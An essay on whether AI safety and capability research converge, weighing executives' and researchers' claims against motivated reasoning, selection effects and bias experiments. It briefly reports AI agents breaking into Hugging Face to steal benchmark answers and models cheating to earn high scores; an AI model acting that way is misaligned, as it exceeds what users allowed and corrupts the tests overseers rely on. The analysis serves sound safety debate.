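# Motivated reasoning and selection effects behind claims that AI safety and capability converge

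## The claim that safety and capability converge, and two ways it can mislead

A convergence claim is any claim that work on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and work on making it more capable use the same methods or advance each other. Executives make these claims to customers and investors, and researchers make them to colleagues. Public policy depends partly on whether the claims are true. If improving products also made them safe, competition between AI companies would produce safety without much help from regulators. If only some kinds of safety improve products, competition will produce those kinds and too little of the others.

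Outsiders find the claim hard to judge. Many of the people who make it gain money, status, work or peace of mind if others believe it. Companies also filter the evidence, since they decide which safety methods to use and which results to publish before outsiders can count the successes.

### Capability, safety and alignment

Capability is what an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An incident from July 2026 shows how far the two can diverge. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #178* (2026) that a swarm of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a standard test called ExploitGym. The break-in required considerable capability,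 but no user had wanted it.

Safety includes both alignment and protection against people who would misuse a perfectly obedient system. According to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, screens scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses out of Claude's training text. This leaves Claude's aims unchanged and improves safety by withholding knowledge, which slightly reduces the model's capability.

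The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. If a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests also starts refusing to help with a chemistry student's homework, the lost usefulness is a tax. The tax is negative when alignment improves performance. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post written mainly for people who work on capability, argues that plenty of past and present research has advanced both alignment and capability, contrary to the common view that the two are unrelated or in conflict.

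The best-known candidate for a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Without some such training, a language model tends to continue whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Researchers who worried about alignment developed RLHF, and chatbots became much more pleasant to use. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Rob Wiblin introduces lectures by Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, and calls it a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. In the lectures, however, Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. A company can therefore increase a model's sales by training it on ratings and still end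 up with a system whose aims nobody intended.

### Who makes the claim and who disputes it

Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of the claim to business students at Stanford in 2026. When the interviewer asked how a safety company manages the tension between safety and revenue, she answered that the two conflict less than people expect. She explained that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk, and that none of them wants Claude to hallucinate, or make things up, more often. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said (McDowell, 2026).

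She put a time limit on that claim, saying that safety and business were fully in alignment "until pretty recently". Now "the tension is about time", she said, because Anthropic had held back a powerful new class of model over its potential in cyberattacks, and customers who wanted it had to wait. The Stanford Daily article *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) also reports this newer tension, but it omits "until pretty recently" from the quotation, so anyone who reads only the quotation sees a stronger claim than the audience heard.

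Hallucination is also a convenient example. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and better at its job, so safety and capability almost have to go together in this case. The example is a poor guide to safety work that removes abilities, such as screening virus papers. Also, "good for business" is mainly a claim about sales.

Anthropic's leaders have made similar claims for years, with growing confidence. In 2024 Jack Clark, the company's policy chief, still called the idea a bet, telling Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic* that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". By December 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was describing to Kahn the "synergies" the company had found between its safety work and models that appeal to large firms. A lot of money depends on the claim. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put the company's value at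 $965 billion, based on its most recent funding round, and described safety as central to its brand.

Yet the same executives also say nearly the opposite. Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei in February as saying that Anthropic faces commercial pressure, which it makes "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". He had complained to Perrigo that the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible behaviour. These remarks are not necessarily admissions against interest, because saying that safety hurts business makes a company look principled, just as saying that safety sells reassures investors.

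Safety researchers inside the companies make a more technical version of the claim. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that, on several measures, models become more aligned as they become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, a safety researcher can feel better about working at a company that builds ever stronger models. Firms that sell alignment work to developers have a more obvious motive to make the claim, since customers will pay more readily for safety that also improves the product.

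Not everyone on the optimistic side has such a stake. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post, argues for a "convergence of interests" because the most likely path to disaster is AI "slop", meaning work that looks right but isn't. Researchers in both camps would want to get rid of it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. He was making a related but different claim, that alignment is going well, and it went against his own interest in keeping his job.

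Critics of the convergence claim mostly point to competition. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that a company which holds back for safety loses customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals. It cites OpenAI's safety framework, which since 2025 has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. A company would have little use for this clause if it expected every safeguard to pay for itself.

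David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a different accusation, which Kahn also reports: that Anthropic plays up the dangers of AI to win rules it is best placed to comply with. Sacks was alleging cynicism, meaning that Anthropic knows it is exaggerating, which is a separate failing from the two that follow.

### Bent belief and filtered evidence

Motivated reasoning is a fault of judgement in which a person steers their reasoning towards a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. A selection effect is a pattern in the evidence that comes from how cases reached the observer. The pattern would appear even if the world were quite different, and it can arise when the speaker's judgement is excellent.

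Suppose a company tries twenty safety methods. Five of them also improve its product, and the company ships those. The other fifteen slow the product down or annoy its users, and the company drops them without telling anyone. A university researcher with no money in AI then studies every safety method in commercial use, finds that all five improve the product, and concludes that safety and capability go together. The researcher's reasoning isn't biased and the count is correct, but the sample excludes the fifteen methods the company dropped.

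Suppose an employee of the same company owns shares in it and has read the internal results for all twenty methods. The employee decides that rushed engineering caused the fifteen disappointments and that each method would have helped the product with a few more months of work. This time the employee had all the evidence, but explained away the disappointing results in a way that favored their own financial interest.

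But suppose the engineering really was rushed, and all twenty methods would improve the product if someone built them properly. Then the researcher and the employee are both right, even though neither had good grounds for the claim. A stake or a filter weakens a person's testimony as evidence for the claim but doesn't make the claim false. Someone who rejects convergence because executives profit from it makes the same kind of mistake as someone who accepts it because executives sound sincere.

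It is useful to distinguish the two faults because they need different repairs. A disinterested outsider who replaced the employee would still see only the five methods the researcher saw, and not the fifteen missing ones. Opening the company's files would help the researcher a great deal, but not the employee, who has already read them.

### How the suspicion reached the AI debate

The suspicion began with a 2016 essay about charity by Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In the essay, an opera lover believes that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. A friend says she cares more about human welfare, and he replies that the opera turns out to be best for that too. Lewis found this suspicious partly because the option that ranks first by one standard seldom ranks first by another, and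 partly because the opera lover was committed to the opera before he had the argument. Lewis thought such a person could still be right, and that the friend should usually keep talking and address the arguments on their merits.

His real targets were fellow effective altruists who had taken up a new moral concern and concluded that it supported what they were already doing. He included himself, because he had once argued this way for global poverty charities. He had no good examples from work on the far future, the part of the movement that included concern about advanced AI, and guessed that the reason was either his own bias or a selection effect.

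Many researchers who feared advanced AI worried about differential progress, that is, whether a piece of research would advance safety faster than it advanced capability. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes the older attitude that most research advances both in practice, so researchers should keep it secret or disclose it carefully. On that view, convergence was a hazard rather than a selling point to offer customers.

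*Safetywashing* (2024) applied this suspicion to measurement. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. The paper compares benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report progress, with models' general capabilities. It finds that it is difficult to predict which safety benchmarks will be uncorrelated with those capabilities, and recommends reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark. This criticism is about evidence and would hold even if every researcher involved were honest.

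Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, accused people inside the leading AI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their work. He made the charge in *What just happened?* (23 August 2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to advance AI capabilities. He also admitted that, some years earlier, he had cast the strongest downvote the site allowed on a forum post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Votes affect what other people read on a forum, so his fear had a small effect on the evidence they saw.

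Both problems came up again in the replies. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, wrote that money and status lead people to find justifications for what they do, and that intelligence only makes the justifications smarter. He also said his group discussed several ways of getting more out of language models in early 2023, judged that these would advance capabilities, and wrote nothing up. The group got almost no credit for that, and a survey of published work will miss it as a case where safety and capability diverged. Ngo granted that the money and prestige he had gained at OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him too.

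The most substantial objection came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work too hard for them to check directly. Marks accepted that alignment research had sped up commercial AI and thought this was almost unavoidable, because many of the faults that customers notice in AI products are alignment failures. He asked for a more careful account of the research's benefits. Ngo answered that this would require judging what would have happened without the research, which he doubted anyone could do reliably.

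Marks and Ngo were closer on whether "capabilities" and "alignment" research can be separated. Marks wrote that the two are not a natural division, and Ngo, in a separate forum reply, asked whether anyone can draw a clear line between them. Marks infers that researchers who avoid capability questions will do worse science, while Ngo infers that people can no longer tell from the label "alignment research" whether a project does good. If there is no clear line, a convergence claim needs restating before anyone can test it, because two kinds of work that nobody can tell apart will converge by definition.

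## Stating which convergence is claimed

Someone who defines alignment loosely enough can make convergence true by definition. If alignment means giving programmers what they want, and a programmer wants a chess program to win, then a program that wins more games is better aligned, and buying a faster computer counts as alignment research. Defining alignment by what a system pursues, not how well it succeeds, avoids this problem. Under that definition, a faster computer doesn't improve the chess program's alignment, because it makes the program stronger without changing its goal.

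Even when the terms are defined, people use "safety and capability go together" to make at least six different claims. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others, and a speaker can shift from a claim that is easy to defend to one that is more useful.

### Six claims that sound alike

The most modest claim is that the two fields share methods. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, because they are "correlated in many ways". For example, companies train models on human ratings both to make them helpful and to make them refuse harmful requests. But shared methods guarantee very little about results, because the same method can serve opposing aims.

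OpenAI's statement also claims that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Dario Amodei goes further in TIME's 2024 profile *Dario Amodei*, arguing that companies have to build and experiment on the most powerful models to learn how to make AI safe. The claim here is that capability helps safety research, which could be true even if every safety method made products worse. TIME noted that the argument is "also good for business", and disclosed that its co-chair and owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

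Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, disputed OpenAI's version before it was published, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent him a draft. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, written when ChatGPT was new, Soares argued that if capability progress stopped at once, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do on the models they already had, such as working out what happens inside them. Both sides could be right, because a backlog of work on old models doesn't rule out problems that only appear in new ones. The claim that safety research needs frontier models is therefore strongest when the speaker can name a problem that a smaller model would not show.

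A bolder claim is that safety work improves products on average. AE Studio, a company that runs its own alignment research programme, argues for it in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay aimed at American policymakers who saw safety as harmful to competitiveness. The company argues that many people assume an alignment tax when the tax is often negative. It lists ten pieces of research as examples and concludes that "on balance, alignment is not a cost".

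Ten successes can't establish an average, since readers don't know how many failures the list leaves out. The examples are also uneven. In one of the better ones, developers marked each step of a model's mathematical reasoning right or wrong, which made its answers more accurate and its reasoning easier to follow. In another, a model repeatedly generates and recombines its own answers to planning problems. This helps it solve more of them, but the essay reports no gain in safety. A third, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin and colleagues, 2023), averages a model's internal settings from before and after training on human feedback, so that the model keeps more of its original abilities. The need for this method is evidence that such training can weaken those abilities. AE Studio does grant that not every alignment technique yields a net gain in capability. It also asks the government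 to support "neglected" alignment research, which is the kind it does.

Any claim about averages also needs a baseline. A safety project may improve a product compared with doing nothing and still impose a tax, if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. Even if the average tax is negative, the easiest very powerful system to build might still be a dangerous one, because an average over today's methods doesn't show how hard it is to make that particular system safe.

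The essay moves from the claim that alignment usually helps to a much stronger one in its last sentence, that aligned approaches "may well be the most capable ones". A method can be far better than average for products without being the best available, so the ten examples would not support this claim even if all of them were sound.

Executives tend to prefer a fifth claim, that the market rewards safety. Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". A Salesforce manager said that customers in finance and health care had pushed his company towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. Salesforce has invested in Anthropic and gains if others believe this, though Kahn adds that independent safety tests support the customers' view. But Kahn also reports that Claude has won business customers largely by doing their work better, especially coding. Microsoft,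 a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation features because Claude handled them better. Since Microsoft had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's models, its choice is good evidence that better performance wins customers. Showing that safety also wins them would require comparing models of about equal ability and price.

Amodei limits the claim that "the market" rewards safety to cases where the buyer is a business. He told Kahn that companies dependent on consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive.

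James Brady, head of engineering at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, offers a more careful version of the claim. He defines an "alignment windfall" as an investment that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months. He also lists many measures that he counts as taxes rather than windfalls, including work to stop AI systems from seeking power and work to make them behave predictably in unfamiliar situations. He advises finding and promoting the windfalls, because competitive companies will adopt them without persuasion.

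His main example is Elicit's own method, which splits a research task into small steps that people can check. Elicit's users risk their reputations by relying on its answers, so he argues that for his company a valuable product and a truthful, transparent one are the same thing. That is plausible for a tool that searches scientific papers, but it doesn't show that the method would help align much more powerful systems. The definition makes this gap easy to miss, because a windfall requires only that the company *expects* the alignment benefit. The company can check its financial expectations against its accounts within a year, but it will have no comparable way to check whether it was right about alignment. His argument ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at Elicit.

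The last claim is that more capable models are safer by default. Boaz Barak's evidence in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* includes models' growing compliance with the written specification of how they should behave. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit AI safety out of optimism, proposes that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) work by confusing the model about how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. A more capable model should be harder to confuse, and so harder to jailbreak.

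He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025), who cut a model's lies from 25% to 5% by training it against a detector that looks for signs of lying in its internal activity. This is encouraging, but it shows a safety method working, and "by default" ought to mean without one. Barak's trend has a similar weakness, because companies changed their safety training between models while capability grew, so the trend alone can't show which of the two improved behaviour.

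| Claim | What would count against it | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The two fields share methods | Important safety work with no use in products, such as removing papers on dangerous viruses from training text | Companies that want to count product research as safety research |
| Safety research needs frontier models | Findings from old or small models that keep holding in the newest ones | Companies that build frontier models, and the safety researchers they employ |
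| Safety work improves products on average | A full count of the methods companies tried, in which most made products worse | Firms that sell alignment research or seek funding for it |
| The best method for products is also the safest | One method that is clearly safer than the most profitable one | Companies that want to choose their methods without regulators |
| The market rewards safety | Customers who leave a safer model for a slightly more capable one | Companies with a reputation for safety, and their investors |
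| More capable models are safer by default | A serious fault that grows with capability when safety training stays the same | Developers who would like to spend less on safety |

### Good for both and best for both

Gregory Lewis's suspicion of the opera lover has a statistical basis that holds whether or not the man is biased.

If there is no convergence between two standards for judging options, an option's score on one gives no information about its score on the other. Under strong convergence, the scores correlate perfectly, so the best option by one standard is also the best by the other. Most real cases show weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, because general fitness helps with both, but there are many exceptions.

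Under weak convergence, the option that is best by one standard will probably do well by the other but is unlikely to be best by it. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains this with an imaginary society in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two unrelated traits. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. (A standard deviation is a unit of spread; on a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) In a group of only ten, probably nobody is exceptionally conscientious. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and a few of them will also be two above average in conscientiousness. Those few have a total of five, compared with about four for a typical member of the most intelligent group. The richest person is therefore probably not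 the most intelligent, even though intelligence makes people richer at every level.

The same reasoning applies to safety methods. Suppose a company can choose among 100 methods and scores each one on safety and on product value. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that follows from the formulas that Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, compares. To find the expected safety of the method with the highest product value, multiply its product score by the correlation:

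0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25

The safest method is expected to score about 2.51 on safety. So a company that chooses purely for product value can expect a method safer than nearly nine in ten of the others, but with only half the safety score of the safest one. Its choice has a more than 90% chance of being safer than average and a roughly one in ten chance of being the safest of the 100. One in ten is much better than the one in a hundred chance a random pick would have, but it is a poor basis for a confident claim. In Gwern's simulations, the correlation has to be about 0.91 before the choice has even odds of being the safest.

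The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption for this example, and a different figure would change the share of safety the company gets. (Lewis describes the same halving but attributes it to an R-squared of 0.5. The multiplier is the correlation, and R-squared is its square, or 0.25 here.) The calculation also leaves out trade-offs, which would make it even rarer for one method to be best for both sales and safety. Ordinary people who run well also throw well, but an elite sprinter trains for sprinting at the expense of throwing. A company that tunes a method very hard for sales may similarly make it less safe.

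Three conditions make a shared winner less surprising. One is a short list of options. With only two methods and a correlation of 0.5, the same method is better on both standards two times in three. A popular piece of evidence for convergence compares just two options, a finished chatbot and the raw model it came from. The chatbot is both safer and more useful, but that gives little reason to think its training method is better on both standards than every other way of training the raw model.

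The same option is also more likely to be best for both safety and products if the two are more strongly correlated, or if the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that a few options are far better than the rest. For example, a way of building AI that was enormously better than any other could plausibly rank first for both. Someone who claims "best for both" should be able to say which of these conditions holds.

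Product value can be correlated with safety even when the best product method isn't the safest, so critics can't use that mismatch to show that the two are unrelated. Gwern points out that two measures with a correlation as high as 0.9999 will eventually have different top items if the list is long enough. Someone who knows only which method is best for products should still guess that it is the safest, because no other single method is a better guess.

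Usually, though, one can test for safety directly. A coach who needs a relay team times the runners and doesn't measure how far they throw. A related measure can be the better guide when a quality is very hard to judge directly, and some dangers of future AI may be like that. Anyone who argues this has to show that product value tracks those dangers better than the available safety tests do, which is much harder than showing that product value is correlated with safety.

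### Why some convergence is likely

The true correlation is probably above zero, mainly because many product faults are alignment faults. If a customer asks for a summary and gets invented facts, the system isn't doing what its user intends, and the company loses business until it fixes this. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described to Kahn what customers want to know in words an alignment researcher could also use: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?"

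Safety and capability research also share tools. A method for seeing what happens inside a model can reveal deception or help an engineer find an ordinary bug. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having AI systems debate each other to keep them aligned with human goals, and in their experiment the debates also made image classification more accurate.

Brady argues that regulation can strengthen the link further by making unsafe methods expensive, and that public awareness can do so by making safe ones profitable, as it did for Volvo when it advertised its crumple zones and airbags. If so, the degree of convergence depends partly on policy. An executive who argues that regulation is unnecessary because the market already rewards safety may be describing a reward that regulation helped create.

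All of this applies best to faults that customers notice and dislike. An AI agent that planned, wrote software and did research extremely well, but had no more concern for people than a human sociopath, would be valuable to its owner as long as the owner could control it. Its customers would have few complaints, so its maker would have little commercial reason to work out how to give it better motives. Commercial pressure could make safety and capability converge strongly on following instructions and reducing hallucination while doing almost nothing about this kind of system.

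### Helping both while capability pulls ahead

A project that advances both safety and capability may still be a bad idea. Differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is the idea that humanity should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety (Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024). A positive correlation between safety and capability doesn't show which of them a project advances faster.

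Soares made this point in his reply to Altman's draft. He agreed that safety and capability work are often connected. But he wrote that capability has traditionally been far ahead, and that if the two kept advancing in the same proportion, or even a slightly better one, the result would be human extinction. OpenAI also accepted, at least in writing, that correlation wasn't enough. The published version of its statement includes a sentence, missing from the draft passage Soares reproduces, saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase.

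He has also attacked the argument that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capability, on the grounds that some research can't be hurried. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of those come in five-year pieces that many people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, the slow pieces will be finished with a year to spare. Now suppose a project immediately completes all 900 years of the divisible work, but also brings AGI forward by two years. That leaves 24 years for work that takes 25, so the project has caused alignment to fail even though it completed nine-tenths of the research.

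The figures are invented, and Soares says he doesn't think reality is this simple, but the example shows that counting units of progress on each side can mislead. How much this matters depends on how much alignment research is slow and sequential. Soares thinks developing the right theoretical concepts is slow and sequential, while observing how current models behave mostly isn't. Most convergence claims concern observing current models, because that work reveals product faults.

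One reader asked whether building AGI has the same structure. If it also depends on a few slow steps, then alignment research that merely improves today's products might not bring AGI forward at all, and the two years would not be lost. Another reply, in the discussion of *A note about differential technological development*, considered the period between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of a strongly superintelligent system. Its writer guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future, and that keeping the systems people actually build close to the limit of what is technically possible might help to lengthen it. On that view, some capability work gives safety work more time, not less as Soares thinks.

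Nobody can check these estimates against events yet, so bias can easily affect them. A third commenter observed that people can use differential progress to justify almost any conclusion, and that researchers will want to conclude that their own work does more good than harm. This warning applies to Soares too. He makes a partial exception for theoretical research on the foundations of intelligent agents, a kind of research in which his institute long specialised. He thinks it is worth pursuing even though it might also advance capability, partly because such researchers are less likely to publish advances that companies could use. His reasons may be good, but they deserve the same scrutiny as an AI company's reasons for building a larger model.

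## Estimating how far a career or financial stake bends belief

Showing that someone gains from a convergence claim is easy, but measuring how far the gain has moved their opinion is much harder. People partly choose jobs that fit what they already believe, so comparing people with and without a stake isn't enough. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people a side at random. If the two sides then disagree about the same facts, the assignment must have caused the disagreement. None of these experiments involved AI, but the participants included professional auditors and students at leading law schools, and several experiments paid participants to be accurate.

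### How a wish becomes a belief

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed a large body of experiments and argued that people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can. Their reasoning feels objective to them because they don't notice that the wish influenced which facts and rules they used.

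A career or financial stake first affects what people look for. Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall their own behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled introverted behaviour sooner and more often, without having to invent any. Similarly, an AI researcher who asks herself when safety work has improved the product will remember different projects from a colleague who asks when it has hindered the product, and both lists may be accurate.

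Wanting a particular answer can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed that people with different goals reason in much the same way but stop at different points. Suppose a researcher hopes that a new safety method won't weaken a model's coding ability. She accepts a test that shows no loss, but doubts one that shows a loss and runs another. Suppose also that the method does weaken coding, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing this. If she runs up to three tests and stops at the first good result, her chance of being misled rises from 20% to 49% (1 − 0.8³), even though she can defend each decision to retest.

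People also judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. Kunda gave participants an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men's caffeine habits made no such difference. Other reasons for thinking caffeine safe therefore probably don't explain the women's doubts, because men who consume a lot of it presumably have those reasons too.

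A motive sometimes makes people reason better. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was green, and most people wrongly ignore how common green cars are when they estimate the chance that the witness is right. People asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer took this into account. Someone with a stake may therefore raise a sound objection that neutral people missed. The objection deserves an answer, but it is also worth checking whether the same person raises it against results they like.

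Kunda stressed that people can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". In one older experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it, but still opposed it. A motive is more likely to shift an opinion than to reverse it, and it can have the most influence when the question is vague. People are more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits they can define to suit themselves, and less so when an experimenter supplies the definition. Similarly, a speaker can interpret "safety and capability go together" to suit themselves far more easily than "this method halved the number of invented facts without lowering coding scores".

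Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias, but timing matters. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements were less prone to some common errors, while people who learned this only afterwards were not. Participants in those studies had no reason to prefer one answer, so a harder test is whether the effect holds when people want to be right but also prefer a particular answer.

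### What happens when people get a side at random

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether bias enters while people read the evidence in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants negotiated over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case, and both knew the other had read them. Each then guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading, while others learned it only after writing down their guesses.

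Everyone had a side and the same money at stake by the time they negotiated, but pairs who had known their sides while reading the case more often failed to settle than pairs who learned them afterward. Autor notes that this difference seemed to disappear once the researchers accounted for how differently the two parties saw the case. A stake acquired after weighing the evidence may therefore distort judgment less than one present from the start, so it is worth asking whether a speaker formed a view of convergence before or after joining an AI company.

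The participants also seem to have been sincere. In similar experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, even though inflating a guess for tactical reasons would only have cost them the bonus.

But the original experiment probably overstates the effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on no effect. They still considered the replication a success, because the difference was in the same direction and was fully explained by how participants weighed the legal arguments. The replication is therefore better evidence for the explanation than for the original effect size.

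A larger and simpler experiment did find a big effect. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) ran a class exercise in which 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court hearing of a real insider-trading case. He assigned each student to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a judge. Afterwards the students predicted anonymously who would win. More than 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than 20% of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. In most of the classes, students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less.

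In two of the semesters, half the students first saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" rather than as an advocate, but the reminder had no detectable effect. Spamann also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this bias, because it continues after the role has ended and the person has nothing left to gain. People may have arranged the facts into a story that suited their side and then kept the story. If so, an employee who sells their shares or leaves the company won't automatically become neutral.

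*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested professionals, who might be harder to sway than students. It used 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, so even the company's auditors rejected its accounts in most cases. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had good reason to be careful, since the consent form mentioned bias and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

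Moore and colleagues then tested whether paying people for accuracy would restore neutral judgement. They recruited 112 people, half of whom acted as advisers to the buyer or seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Hearing the client's own figure first could explain some of the gap, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for that.

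The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Advisers were also overconfident in a second version of the experiment, where 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

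The way the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Those on a fixed fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it, which suggests that loyalty to a client can bias people without any money at stake. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence that money has no effect of its own, because the 56 advisers were split between two sides and three kinds of pay, with only about nine people in each combination.

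Having people list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better than payment. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) returned to the motorcycle lawsuit with 98 business students, whose course grades depended on the result. In 23 of the 49 pairs, the students had to list these weaknesses before negotiating. Only one of those pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26. The gap between the two sides' predictions of the award averaged about $4,700 in the pairs that made lists and $21,800 in the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected the other side to show it and thought they were immune. A speaker who admits to having a stake has therefore done less to correct for it than one who can set out the best evidence against their own position.

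### How large the effect is

The experiments with lawyers and auditors allow a rough estimate. In Spamann's exercise, the odds that a student predicted a government win were above 1 to 1 on the government's side and below 1 to 4 on the defendant's, a difference of more than a factor of four. If both sides were equally biased, each was at least a factor of two away from neutral. Spamann warns that the bias may not be equal, because the experiment shows only that the sides disagree, not which is closer to the truth. Working for the company instead of the investor raised the auditors' odds of approval by a factor of about 1.5. That figure is already close to a comparison with neutral, because an investor mostly wants to know the truth.

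Suppose a neutral person would have an even chance of accepting a doubtful claim. A stake that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises that chance to 60%, and one that doubles the odds raises it to 67%. A shift of that size could decide a close question, but it would rarely make someone accept a claim that the evidence plainly contradicts. The shift applies to each person's judgement, so if everyone in a company has a similar stake, their errors will be in the same direction and won't cancel out when they confer.

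### What an experiment can't show about a career

An hour-long classroom experiment may be a poor guide to how far ten years in an industry bends belief. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They wanted to explain a series of American financial scandals, but the theory is plausible for any job in which the compromises are small and frequent. A short experiment can't test it, though, and bias may not keep growing over time. In one of Spamann's semesters, students had their roles for five days instead of half an hour, and the gap between the two sides was smaller. This comparison is only suggestive, because Spamann didn't choose that class at random and its students also read a longer extract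 from the court's opinion.

A career provides feedback, which these experiments lacked. A researcher who keeps predicting that safety methods will improve the product, and keeps being wrong, ought to learn from it. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would teach litigants much, because someone who loses in court can blame an unfair judge. An AI researcher can similarly blame rushed engineering. Feedback should work better on a claim about next month's product than on one about systems nobody has built, because those systems have not yet had a chance to fail.

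People who must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know tend to think more carefully, but Moore and colleagues point out that people who answer to someone with known preferences tend to move towards those preferences. An employee of an AI company may have both kinds of audience, with sceptical reviewers outside the company and a manager who has already announced that safety is good for business.

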